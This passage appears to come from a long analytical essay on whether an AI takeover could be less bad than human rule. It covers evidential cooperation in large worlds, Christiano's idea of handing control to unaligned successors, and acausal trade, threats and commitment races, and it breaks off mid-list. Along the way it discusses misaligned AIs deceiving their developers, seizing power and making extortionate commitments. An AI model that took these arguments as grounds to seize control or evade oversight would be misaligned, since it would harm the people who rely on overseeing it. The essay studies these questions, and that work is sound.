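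ECL also makes it less bad to leave space to aliens. Suppose someone values space settled by aliens at 18% of space settled by their own side, and aliens would take two thirds of what Earth's successors leave. If nobody from Earth expands, the result is worth 0.12. Finnveden's multiplier of 2.5 raises the 18% to 45% and the result to 0.30, so an AI takeover would have to be considerably better than before to beat no expansion. Finnveden concludes that preventing extinction from causes other than AI also becomes somewhat less valuable, though again by less than half. Because preventing takeover and preventing extinction both lose some value, the balance between them changes less than the value of either.

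The effect may be larger for suffering. Some people's idea of a good future depends on many details specific to humans, whereas almost any mind that can suffer might object to suffering. Finnveden imagines that ten times as many distant agents share a person's concern about suffering as share their idea of a good future, but their choices correlate half as strongly with that person's. Preventing suffering then becomes five times as important relative to creating that good future.

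This could affect the ranking directly. In the earlier illustration, an AI takeover was worth 0.2, a wasteful human ruler 0.3 and a cruel one −0.5, and a one in eight chance of cruelty brought human rule down to the AI's level. If the cruel ruler's whole score comes from suffering and ECL multiplies it by five, it becomes −2.5, and human rule is worth

7/8 × 0.3 − 1/8 × 2.5 = −0.05.

But an AI might also create suffering, and the same multiplier would apply to that suffering. Finnveden says he has thought less about this than about any other possible implication on his list, so his argument supports paying attention to cruelty more than it supports ranking human rule below AI takeover.

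### Making any AI a better neighbour

Finnveden draws a stronger conclusion about work on how an AI would treat other civilizations, whether it meets them or only infers that they exist. The multiplier of 1.5 to 10 applies to this work because preventing spite and rash early commitments would benefit civilizations with very different values.

Suppose someone can spend a year either on aligning AI with human values or on making it cooperate better with others if alignment fails. On Finnveden's middle figures, a benefit to a random civilization counts 0.18 times as much as an equal benefit to human values without ECL, and 0.45 times as much with it. The cooperation work therefore has to benefit other civilizations more than about 5.6 times as much as the alignment work would benefit human values without ECL, or about 2.2 times as much with it. The result still depends on how much good each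 year of work would do, which the multiplier doesn't measure.

Such work doesn't support letting a misaligned AI take over, since an AI that serves human values, or a human ruler's AI advisers, could also treat aliens well or badly. ECL makes any difference between how a misaligned AI and a human ruler would treat other civilizations more important, but it doesn't establish which would treat them better.

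One possible project is to make AI sympathetic to ECL. A misaligned AI that accepted ECL might avoid acting against distant civilizations' values, and might even leave humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone. ECL would give the AI a reason to leave humanity a solar system only if some distant agents cared specifically about the survival of young civilizations, and cared about it more than anything else the AI could do with the same resources. Oesterheld thinks it may be most important that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory.

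But teaching early systems about ECL could backfire. Under evidential decision theory, a choice can only be evidence about things the agent does not already know, so an AI that learned too early what distant civilizations do would lose any evidential influence over them. Thinking about distant agents might also lead an immature AI to make binding commitments before it understood the consequences, although Finnveden suggests that ECL could discourage this, since rushing to commit is uncooperative. He raises the possibility of keeping early AI systems away from these topics until they and their overseers are more competent. He finds it harder still to say which values a misaligned AI should have to please other misaligned AIs, or even whether a given change would help or harm.

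### Whether correlation should count

A strict causal decision theorist, who sets D at zero, can reject all of this. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* responds with several cases where causal reasoning seems to lead to bad choices. In one, by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a person must take one of two bets on a proposition P.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | win $10 | lose $1 |
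| **Bet 2** | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause this person to take Bet 2. Nothing they do now can change the past, and Bet 1 leaves them $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so Ahmed argues that a causal theorist must take Bet 1. But anyone who takes Bet 1 can be confident that P is false and that they will lose $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 can be confident of winning $1.

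Evidential decision theory has awkward cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that some people have a condition that causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Giving up smoking would not prevent cancer, yet choosing not to smoke seems to be evidence that one lacks the condition. A common defence is that smokers already feel the desire, so the choice gives them no further evidence. Oesterheld adds that this kind of correlation comes from a common cause, such as a gene, whereas the correlation in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) comes from two agents working through the same reasoning. Some decision theories use only correlations based on shared reasoning, and so recommend both smoking and cooperating.

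MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that people who are unsure which decision theory is right could still have reason to act on ECL, because far more is at stake if evidential decision theory is correct. If they have 10% confidence in it and a thousand times as much is at stake if it is true, evidential considerations outweigh causal ones by about a hundred to one. The argument is much less attractive when the confidence is one in a billion, since it would then justify acting on almost any absurd theory with high enough stakes. Another difficulty is that totals can't be compared in the usual way in an infinite universe. If infinitely many people each gain $1, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if each gains $2. Every theory that adds up value across the universe has this problem, but it is harder to set aside for ECL, which depends on the universe being large.

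Some distant agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do. In that case, our cooperation would be evidence that they are less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld replies that this can happen only to a very limited extent. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. He proves that among n agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between two agents (a measure of how far their choices move together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is practically zero in a universe with many agents.

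### Whether we correlate with those who disagree with us

A more damaging objection concerns who our counterparts are, and it applies even if evidential reasoning is sound. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AIs do, and suspects the same is true of superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In that case, b/a in Finnveden's formula would be close to zero. With f at 18% and b/a at 0.01, the multiplier is only 1.05.

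Jim Buhler's 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which he no longer fully agrees with, makes a similar case at more length. He argues that two agents who accept the same decision theory may still choose independently. For their choices to be correlated, they must also process information similarly enough, and have seen similar enough evidence, to reach the same beliefs about how alike they are. He argues that people are so changeable that even a different mood, or hearing an argument from a different person, could remove the correlation.

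Buhler points out that Alice's decisions after lunch are more likely to match her own decisions before lunch than those of a random believer in ECL from another galaxy. He infers that when two agents' decisions are linked, it is usually because the agents share an origin, such as similar genes or experiences. That would tend to give them similar values too, so the agents most likely to reciprocate would be those who already wanted the same things. A few agents with different values might also reciprocate, but Buhler doubts that anyone could work out what they value, so trying to help them would probably mean sacrificing one's own goals for nothing.

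Oesterheld had anticipated part of this objection. He replies that an agent can follow evidential decision theory with almost any values, so agents can share a decision theory without sharing values. Finnveden similarly argues that the case for ECL is much the same whatever one's values are, so a person who finds it convincing has some evidence that other thinkers will too, including those with different values. But he also takes the objection seriously, because a particular decision may mostly be evidence about people in very similar situations, and shared values may be part of what makes the situations similar.

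The lunch example is weaker than it looks, because a thousand strangers who each have a 1% chance of following Alice's choice matter more than one near-copy with a 50% chance. The strangers would add ten cooperators on average. Buhler also treats the link between two agents as either present or absent to keep the argument simple, but ECL can work through very slight changes in probability.

However, a large universe contains more near-copies as well as more strangers, so size alone does not save the argument for ECL. Oesterheld's point about huge numbers shows that the total influence may be vast, but not how much of it falls on agents with different values. Finnveden's multiplier depends only on that share. A hundredfold increase in the number of civilizations of every kind would leave the multiplier unchanged.

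Averaging over his uncertainty, Finnveden thinks one person's decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share their values as about people who do. He was comparing groups of humans, and the figure for aliens could well be lower. If b/a were 0.1 and f were 18%, the multiplier would be about 1.5, at the bottom of his range. That seems safer to use than 2.5, and anyone convinced by DiGiovanni should use a figure closer to 1. DiGiovanni later wrote that the essay "basically holds up" but that other topics were more important. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, a list of the ECL literature, says the subject is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

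Distant agents may also have completely different options. One civilization might be deciding how to build its first AI while another decides how to use a hundred galaxies, and it is unclear which of the second's choices corresponds to a given choice by the first. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that both could make the same general commitment, to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone who practises ECL, so that their concrete options would not need to match.

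The suggestion relies on agents being able to bind their future selves. A person can sincerely resolve to help a wide range of values, then years later face a real decision that requires a specific sacrifice. Their choice may be evidence mainly about others facing the same kind of decision, and only weak evidence about who made a similar resolution long before. Advanced AIs might be able to rewrite their own goals so that they keep the commitment. Humans mostly can't, so the suggestion is more convincing for future AIs than for people deciding what to do today.

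### Whether human choices are evidence about AI choices

Cooperation with distant misaligned AIs counts in favor of an AI takeover only if human choices are evidence about what those AIs do. Finnveden thinks human choices are less likely to be evidence about what AIs do than about what evolved aliens do, because AI minds probably differ more from human minds and AIs will probably face different decisions. For example, people today are deciding how to build AI safely, while a misaligned AI might be deciding how to deceive its makers or what to do with a planet it has already taken over.

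An AI built on Earth learns from human writing, which might lead it to reason about cooperation much as people do. But most of the misaligned AIs that matter here were built by aliens and did not learn from anything human. Any resemblance between their reasoning and ours would have to come from the logic of the problem, which any capable thinker could discover. Finnveden says that on reflection he might find cooperation with distant AIs as reasonable as cooperation with evolved species, but for now he leans towards the evolved species.

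If the link holds with evolved aliens but not with AIs, the approval of distant AIs does not count in favor of an AI takeover, while harm to evolved civilizations still counts for more than it would without ECL. ECL would then make an AI takeover look worse if the AI treated aliens more harshly than a human ruler would, and better if it treated them more kindly.

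## Handing control to an unaligned AI as reciprocity between civilizations

If a civilization's choices are evidence about what other civilizations choose, giving power to an AI with its own goals could be a form of cooperation. Other civilizations may face the same choice, and some of the minds they put in charge might share human values. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explored this idea in a 2018 essay, asking which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see inherit the universe. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI could have terrible goals or admirable ones.

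### What makes a successor good

Christiano counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather put it in charge of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. The standard rises if aliens would settle the space that an extinct humanity left behind. With the earlier illustrative value of 0.47 for space left to others, the gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.47, or about 0.95.

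His guess for unaligned AI in general is far lower. If forced to give a number, he would say that an unaligned AI pursuing its own ends recovers 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to build an aligned one, though he thought more reflection could move this down to 0% or above 90%. At 0.25, an unaligned AI would be worse than leaving space to aliens, at 0.47, but at 0.9 it would be much better. The 25% is also an average, so it could mean that one unaligned AI in four is as good as an aligned one and the rest are worthless. It would then matter a great deal which one people built.

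Christiano separates whether an AI can suffer or flourish from whether its goals are worth achieving. He thinks the long-run future depends mostly on the goals. People might owe an AI decent treatment without owing it control of the universe, and he worries that compassionate people will confuse the two. Developers may soon be able to make AIs that seem more human than humans do, and anyone who objected to giving such an AI power would look like a moral monster. He accepts that people could also be cruel to AIs that deserve sympathy.

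Christiano considers a corporation as good a comparison for AI as the one many people use, humanity's children, who will spread through space and make their own strange art. An automated PepsiCo might settle the galaxies in pursuit of some goal distantly derived from profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) quotes his essay and argues that low estimates of unaligned AI's value owe a lot to the stereotype of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The corporation is a more realistic example than the paperclip maker, but it doesn't give much more reason for optimism.

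### The golden rule between civilizations

Christiano's first argument for handing over power starts from ordinary morality. He wants to help people who can offer him nothing in return, largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would be as uneasy about Earth cheating the people of Alpha Centauri as about one country cheating another.

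If alignment is hard, humanity and an unaligned AI may be in a similar relationship. Humans start with all the power only because they were here first. They could insist on an AI that serves them, but trying might carry a large risk of extinction or of producing an AI nobody would be happy with. A good cosmic citizen might instead give control to an utterly alien mind. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as humanity did. Real AI systems almost certainly don't, and he calls the actual situation very confusing.

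Bostrom gives reasons to doubt the argument even when the symmetry looks good. Suppose humanlike species built all the powerful AIs in the universe, and every goal a new AI might have already has plenty of supporters among them. Bostrom thinks it would still be very shaky to infer that adding another AI from the same range is fair to the rest. For example, a thousand AIs that each want high reward for themselves gain nothing from another AI that wants high reward for itself. He suggests that existing civilizations probably care more about how cooperative a newcomer is than about what it wants. If so, the AI's likeness to its makers is a poor guide to whether a handover would benefit others, and its conduct is a better one.

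### Trading worlds with simulated civilizations

Christiano's other argument includes a check on conduct. He imagines a deliberately implausible way to build an AI:

1. Simulate a planet like Earth.
2. Keep running and restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilization.
3. When that civilization is slightly less mature than our own, show it the real world and give it control.

The simulated people would be the AI. They might run a thousand times faster than biological humans, so they could soon overtake their makers. Ecological disasters would not threaten them, and they could align their own AIs more easily because those AIs would not think much faster than they do. If every civilization did this, each would give up its home and receive another in a different civilization's project. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

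But some civilizations would accept a new world without giving up their old one. Suppose that half of 100 civilizations are willing to trade, that a civilization that keeps its own world has a 10% chance of destroying it, and that nothing goes wrong after a handover. The table shows who ends up with the 100 worlds.

| What the willing civilizations do | Worlds held by the willing | Worlds held by the unwilling | Worlds lost |
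|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep their worlds and gamble** | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| **Hand over to any simulated civilization** | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| **Hand over only to one that would do the same** | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Without a test, the willing civilizations do far worse than if they had gambled, because half the civilizations they release are unwilling. Christiano proposes examining a simulated civilization and releasing it only if it would have done the same for others. If the willing place no value on worlds held by the unwilling, they gain from trading only when the test is accurate enough that more than 90% of the civilizations they release are willing. If they value those worlds half as much as their own, 80% is enough.

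A civilization willing to hand over its world should pass the test only if it would also test its own successor. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, giving control to a civilization that would hand its world to anyone is no better than giving control to one picked at random.

Christiano thinks testers could often predict the result without simulating a whole civilization. To predict what modern humanity would do, they might never need to simulate more than 100,000 people. If only a tenth of civilizations were willing, the testers would need about ten attempts, and so ten times the resources. He admits that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI and that the idea sounds insane.

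The thought experiment is meant to show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He then argues that there are probably many. It seems unlikely to him that it matters morally if the simulated planets are 10% smaller than real ones, or if the programmers favour accidents that help life along. He holds these intuitions weakly, and they give only limited support for extending the argument to the AI systems that companies build, which have no evolutionary history and no society of their own.

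### A version for causal decision theorists

The exchange appeals most naturally to people who think their choice is linked to the choices of others like them. Christiano thinks it should also move a causal decision theorist, because nobody can be sure they are outside a simulation. Somebody else might be simulating our civilization to test our willingness to make the exchange, in which case our decision would causally determine whether they release us.

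Let p be the chance that we are inside such a test, and let v be the value to us of a world run by the civilization we would release. From the inside, being willing wins a world worth 1 and being unwilling wins nothing. From the outside, a handover is worth v and the gamble is worth 0.9. Handing over is better when

p + (1 − p) × v > (1 − p) × 0.9.

If v is zero, p has to be above 47%. If v is 0.7, it only has to be above 17%.

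These probabilities are high for such a strange possibility, but the scheme could produce them. If one civilization in ten is willing, 100 outside civilizations include 10 willing ones, and each runs ten simulations on average, making 100 simulated civilizations, as many as there are outside. If one in a hundred is willing, the single willing civilization runs about a hundred simulations, and the totals are again equal. On this count p is 50%, and the number of civilizations taking part makes little difference apart from the resources required.

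If the scheme is as impractical as Christiano admits, perhaps nobody carries it out, and p is close to zero. Tests that save computation by never simulating a whole society would also make it less likely that a society like ours is in a simulation. Christiano adds that the argument depends on how well the simulators can judge intentions. A civilization that could appear willing to hand over control and then break its word would win its freedom without giving up anything.

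### Predicting a civilization that is predicting others

Commenters on the essay doubted that the test could work. A civilization that we simulate perfectly must use less computing power than we do, and any civilization it simulates must use even less, so with perfect simulation control can pass only to smaller and smaller civilizations. To avoid this, testers have to use an incomplete model of a civilization to predict what it would do, while that civilization is making the same kind of prediction about others.

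One participant thought this was fairly easy. Each civilization could follow the rule of releasing its candidate with a probability equal to the chance that the candidate would follow the same rule. If the candidate tried to run an enormous simulation of its own, the testers could fake the results and watch what it did next. Simulating a person who believes they have seen the output of a vast computation takes about as much computing power as simulating the person. Anyone able to rerun evolution would also have the computing power for many trials, and could recruit some of the simulated people to explain how their society makes decisions.

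The critic replied that the rule is defined in terms of itself, so it needs mathematics that nobody has yet worked out. The testers would also need to understand alien societies well enough to predict their behaviour in a situation the testers couldn't reproduce, which might be about as hard as aligning an AI. *What can we say about the cosmic host* raises the doubt about Bostrom's norms that very different minds may not think alike, and that doubt applies here too.

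The critic has the stronger argument here. Faking the results is a clever answer to the problem of size, but it doesn't make aliens easier to understand, and even one mistake in ten could wipe out the benefit.

### Counting the same reason twice

Another commenter asked whether Christiano risked being too nice. Someone who cares about aliens for their own sake and also adopts a decision theory that favours helping them may be counting one intuition twice. Suppose a person values a benefit to aliens 0.3 times as much as the same benefit to humans, and 0.2 of the 0.3 comes from the feeling that one should treat others as one would wish to be treated. If a theory of cooperation then recommends adding 0.2 for the same reason, the total becomes 0.5, though the right answer is still 0.3.

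Christiano answered that the golden rule is an intuition that comes before any clear division between values and decision theory. If decision theory explained the intuition, it would be weaker evidence that he valued aliens directly, and vice versa. He would still endorse some forms of double counting. His answer is reasonable, but it leaves each person to work out how much of their concern for aliens would survive the explanation. Evidential cooperation in large worlds has the same problem, because a person's initial estimate of how much they care about other civilizations may already include a sense of reciprocity.

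### When a successor is worse than extinction

In Christiano's gamble, the bad outcome is extinction, but a bad successor could be worse. Using the reasoning behind the replacement share, a commenter argued that if aliens with valuable lives could one day settle our part of the universe, an expansionist AI with no moral value is much worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. Humanity also has only one chance to get a handover right.

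An indifferent AI might also do active harm. Pain guides the behaviour of many kinds of animals, which suggests it may be a simple way to make a mind avoid damage. Another commenter argued that an AI that didn't care about suffering might build vast numbers of workers that could feel pain, if that was the most efficient design. A human ruler's machines might suffer too, but a ruler with some sympathy could ask for a different design.

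One reader said they could be fairly happy even with a universe of paperclips, because humanity would have left a permanent mark. Christiano treated the disagreement as one of degree, arguing that even if a universe of paperclips were halfway between extinction and a flourishing future, avoiding it would still be nearly as important.

### Directly and indirectly good successors

The discussion also produced a distinction, which Christiano accepted, between directly and indirectly good successors. An AI is a directly good successor if what it does with our part of the universe is good by our values. It is an indirectly good successor if our handing it control is linked to aligned AI receiving control of some remote place. A directly good successor adds to S, the value of the space that Earth's successors settle, and an indirectly good one adds to D, what our choices imply for civilizations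 we can never meet.

Handing over control can produce either S or a benefit from reciprocity without the other. Suppose people release a simulated species whose art and customs mean nothing to them, so that S is close to zero. They may still have made a good bargain if a distant civilization releases a humanlike species for the same reasons. Alternatively, an AI might make excellent use of the galaxies but have no interest in whether anyone reciprocates, in which case all of the benefit is in S.

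Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors. He also thought the line between directly and indirectly good successors was blurred. The distinction depends partly on whether people should choose as though they did not yet know which civilization they belonged to. Someone who reasons that way might describe the result either as caring about aliens or as trading with them.

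### Rulers who have taken power

Christiano wrote about giving power away and did not discuss rulers who seize it, so applying his test to them is an inference from his essay. A civilization passes the test if it would hand its world to strangers when keeping it was dangerous, trusting others to do the same. An AI that overthrew its makers and a person who overthrew a government have each done nearly the opposite, so on their records both should fail.

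A human usurper and an AI that seizes power may not have equally bad records. The human nearly always breaks an existing arrangement, such as a constitution, an oath of office or the trust of colleagues, while the AI might never have received a fair offer. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill recommended training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. An AI that seized power despite such a contract would reveal much more about itself than one whose only alternative was having its goals rewritten.

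Suppose that half of all AIs able to take over are cooperative, meaning they are disposed to keep fair agreements. With no agreement on offer, 10% of the cooperative AIs and 40% of the others seize power. An AI that takes over then has a 20% chance of being cooperative. If people had offered a credible deal, and only 1% of the cooperative AIs and 20% of the others still seized power, the chance would be about 5%. The human usurper's case is closer to the second calculation. However, an AI that took over would probably have deceived its developers for a long time beforehand, which is also evidence that it isn't cooperative.

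A takeover by either ruler would also forfeit any credit that a voluntary handover might have earned. In the exchange of worlds, a distant civilization releases humans because humans would have released somebody else. People who lose control of an AI by accident have shown no such willingness, so the AI does not become an indirectly good successor just by ending up in charge. Under human rule, a tester would have to ask what the ruler would do, and someone who broke the rules to gain the world is unlikely to give it to strangers to avoid a 10% risk. This reciprocity therefore adds little or nothing to D under either outcome. An AI that seized power could still be a directly good successor, but that depends on its goals, and the test reveals very little about them.

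### Keeping the choice open

Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one. His reason was option value, the benefit of being able to decide later. People with aligned AI could think for as long as they liked and still hand over power, but they could not take it back afterward. He saw a good successor as a plausible fallback in case alignment proved too difficult. He also thought it urgent to study which AIs would be good successors, because this question, unlike most in moral philosophy, can't wait until people have solved alignment.

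Christiano was still not keen on a handover five years later. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he said that he did not want to give the world to some random AI shaped by web text and by what made money. He expected that even in 100 years he would be unhappy with a plan to discard humans and start afresh with machines. He was then a trustee of the AI company Anthropic, and did not want it or any other single company to make such a decision. He said that most of the goodness of humans comes from what they could become if they had a long time to think. He likes people today better than those of 500 years ago, and those better than the people of 5,000 years earlier.

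Human rule would preserve much less of this option value than a free society with aligned AI, because the ruler's AI would keep the ruler's options open and close everyone else's. Christiano objects to letting one company choose humanity's successor, and his objection applies even more strongly to one person.

Still, a human ruler might relent, or might leave power to a successor who did. In the earlier illustration, the wasteful ruler's use of space was worth 0.3. If there is also a 10% chance that the regime eventually lets people deliberate freely and reach a future worth 1, human rule is worth 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, and its lead over an AI worth 0.2 grows from 0.1 to 0.17. An AI might also give power back, but only if it cared about what people wanted, which is doubtful if it had just taken control from them. Human rule loses this added advantage if the ruler sets AI systems to preserve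 the regime's goals forever.

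## How acausal trade could make an AI takeover partly valuable, or harmful

An AI that seized power might fill some of its galaxies with things people value, even if it cared about none of them, because distant agents might do something it wants in return. In acausal trade, unlike evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), each side makes concessions conditional on what it predicts the other would do in return. Such trade could make an AI takeover less bad, but agents that can make conditional promises to strangers can also make conditional threats.

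### How strangers could trade

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips controls the space around Earth, and a civilization far beyond its reach wants happy minds. The civilization works out that AIs like this one probably exist, and roughly how they reason. It adopts a policy of turning some of its own galaxies into paperclips if such AIs would create happy minds in some of theirs. The AI, in turn, works out that civilizations with this policy probably exist. It concludes that keeping every galaxy for itself would mean fewer paperclips elsewhere, so it creates happy minds in some of its galaxies.

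Neither side receives anything from the other, or even learns for certain that the other exists. The AI therefore has reason to trade only if it wants paperclips everywhere, including in places it can never see, and believes that giving up resources makes the other side more likely to make paperclips in return. If it gives up 10 galaxies in the hope of 20 galaxies' worth of paperclips, it gains only if doing so raises the chance that they are made by more than 50 percentage points.

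Whether an AI would reason like this depends partly on its decision theory. A participant in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* thinks that evidential and updateless decision theory both seem, at first pass, to support such trade. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned which situation it was in. The participant adds that even a causal decision theorist could trade through simulations. An agent that might be inside its partner's simulation can cause a reward by behaving well there.

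### Where the gains come from

A plain swap of resources benefits neither party. Suppose the AI wants paperclips, the civilization wants happy minds, and each holds 100 galaxies, any of which can yield one unit of either. Both have linear values, so the hundredth unit matters to them as much as the first, and neither cares where the units are. Without trade, each gets 100 units of what it wants. If each devotes 10 galaxies to the other's goal, each gets 90 units from its own galaxies and 10 from the other's, which is still 100. Any other rate of exchange would leave one party worse off, as would spending resources to work out the deal.

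Trade requires the parties or their circumstances to differ. The table gives invented examples, in which each party measures its gains and losses in its own galaxies.

| Source of gain | Example | AI gives up, gains | Civilization gives up, gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | A plain swap | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| **Different concern for regions** | Each cares twice as much about the other's region as about its own | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |
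| **Different costs** | Each one's galaxies are three times as good for making what the other wants | 10, 30 | 10, 30 |
| **Diminishing returns** | The civilization values a first foothold near Earth as much as 20 galaxies at home | 1, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **A very cheap concession** | The AI can avoid creating suffering at almost no cost | 0.001, 0.5 | 0.5, 5 |

An agent in an infinite universe has to decide how much weight to give each region, and there is no agreed way to do so. Two thoughtful agents could easily choose different weights. When a trade relies on diminishing returns instead, only one party needs to have them. In the table, the AI values every galaxy equally and trades one for ten.

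These trades benefit both sides by their own standards, but not necessarily by an outsider's. An outsider who values happy minds equally everywhere gains nothing when the traders care about different regions, because ten galaxies of happy minds appear near Earth and ten disappear far away. The same outsider loses when the trade relies on diminishing returns, because the civilization has turned ten galaxies of happy minds into paperclips to get one. The outsider clearly gains only when the traders need different amounts of resources to produce the same things, or when a concession takes few resources. Counting the good things in the AI's territory without subtracting what its partner gave up therefore overestimates the value of trade.

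### How much trade might add

The main published guesses come from a 2024 discussion. Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, wrote in *Eric Neyman's Shortform* that people in the field had not thought enough about whether a world with aligned AI would be better by their own values. He asked whether a misaligned AI's world would be worth roughly nothing or have substantial value.

Greenblatt answered that AI control is probably somewhat worse than having no civilization from Earth in space, because aliens might use that space instead, but considerably better than leaving distant galaxies unused forever. He guessed that perhaps half of the value of AI control comes from acausal trade and half from what the AI itself would want.

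He also gave estimates that leave out trade. If his own control of the universe is worth 1, he put human control at about two thirds and AI control at about a ninth, but said he was incredibly unconfident in these numbers. Doubling the AI figure to allow for trade makes it two ninths, or a third of the value of human control instead of a sixth. But if humans also gained a ninth through trade, human control would rise to seven ninths, and the gap would be five ninths, the same as without trade.

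Another commenter asked why Greenblatt took these values to be positive. The commenter's best guess was that a universe under a misaligned AI has negative expected value, partly because they put some weight on suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering. They pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI risk, had warned in 2018 that the value could be negative.

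Greenblatt replied that an AI's own goals would most likely produce almost nothing of value, but might produce something good. He expected any accidental suffering to be far less bad than the best experiences are good, for the same amount of computation. He was also fairly optimistic about dealings between civilizations, because carrying out a threat wastes resources.

The commenter also worried that a misaligned AI from Earth would compete with kinder civilizations for influence. There may be AIs elsewhere that a distant agent could manipulate or take over just by reasoning about them, and those civilizations might want to influence these AIs for good purposes. The commenter suggested that our universe is such a small part of everything that most of the good or harm done by Earth's successors may come from such influence. A misaligned AI's bad influence elsewhere could then outweigh all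 the good it did at home for its trading partners.

Greenblatt guessed that extortion accounts for less than 5% of usable resources, weighted by how much he cares about them, and that the gains from trade might equal 10% of our universe's value. He thought the two percentages were roughly comparable but was wildly uncertain about both. On these figures, even if a takeover moved every extorted resource from kind actors to the AI, the loss would be at most half the gain.

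He also argued that trade doesn't become more important relative to the direct value of what happens here just because our universe is a small part of everything distant civilizations care about. If our universe is a millionth of that total, they will also devote only about a millionth of their resources to influencing it, so trade is no larger compared with direct value than it would be if our universe were half of the total. Trade becomes the larger part only if outsiders care more about this region, relative to others, than its ruler does.

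Greenblatt thinks this is reasonably likely, so he agrees with the commenter that dealings with distant civilizations may account for most of the value at stake. They disagree about whether an AI would make those dealings better or worse. His reply removes one reason for expecting outside influence to dominate, but it doesn't show that the influence would be good.

### Threats and commitment races

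A misaligned AI could adopt a policy of creating misery unless civilizations that value happy minds make paperclips. Those that give in lose some of their resources to a goal they think is worthless, and if they refuse and the AI carries out the threat, it creates suffering. An AI that correctly predicts refusal has no reason to make the threat, so each side has an incentive to commit first, as neighbouring regimes do in a commitment race.

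Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes agents who choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and will themselves give in to any threat that is credible enough.

Between agents who never meet, "first" means earlier in an agent's thinking, not earlier in time. An agent learns about others by thinking about them, and once it understands that a stranger is firmly committed, its best response is to yield. It can avoid this only by making its own commitment earlier, when it knows less. Bluffing doesn't work, because others base their decisions on what they can infer about its actual reasoning.

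Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

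Damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI, unlike a person, can bind itself permanently by changing its code, and that it may have less reputation to protect and less retaliation to fear. People also fight more when no authority stands above them, and no authority stands above civilizations that are out of contact.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more hopeful. Before it models any potential blackmailer, a civilization could commit to never giving in. A blackmailer would see that threatening it gains nothing, and would threaten only those who had made no such commitment. The essay accepts that this solution is incomplete, because an aggressor could also commit early. Greenblatt prefers to commit to working out what the right procedure for making commitments would have been, then acting as though he had followed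 it from the start. He expects this to work in practice but says that isn't obvious.

The Center on Long-Term Risk set out a more technical approach in a 2026 research agenda. It considers two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how such agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, they could agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one.

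An agent could also give its successor a surrogate goal, a harmless concern that the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal. Suppose an AI that values happy minds builds a successor that dislikes the destruction of a certain kind of crystal slightly more than it dislikes suffering. A blackmailer would then do best to threaten the crystals. The successor would concede as much as it would have before, but if bargaining failed, the blackmailer would destroy crystals instead of causing suffering.

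Even agents who would all benefit from such an arrangement might not adopt it. An agent that knows conflict has become less harmful may demand more, and a partner who foresees this may refuse to take part. Two agents may also insist on different arrangements. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, so this option may disappear early. If a sensible safety rule forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills every human, the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default, but does not think this is overwhelmingly likely.

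How much the remaining risk matters depends on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. Suppose trade adds value equal to 10% of the best use of a region. Let t be the share of the region's resources that goes into carrying out threats, and let k be how many times worse the worst use of a resource is than the best use is good. Threats cancel the gains from trade when

t × k = 10%.

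If the worst use of the region is as bad as the best use is good (k = 1), threats have to use 10% of the region to cancel the benefits of trade. Greenblatt thought the worst use might be 5 times as bad as the best is good, which lowers the figure to 2%. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view might set k at 100, which lowers it to 0.1%. Because the answer depends on k, two people could agree about everything an AI would do and still disagree about whether its dealings with other civilizations made the universe better.

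### Paying an AI to spare humanity

Leaving humanity alive is a concession that an AI could make very cheaply. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that humans who succeed at alignment could pay for it in worlds where others like them fail. He proposes three steps:

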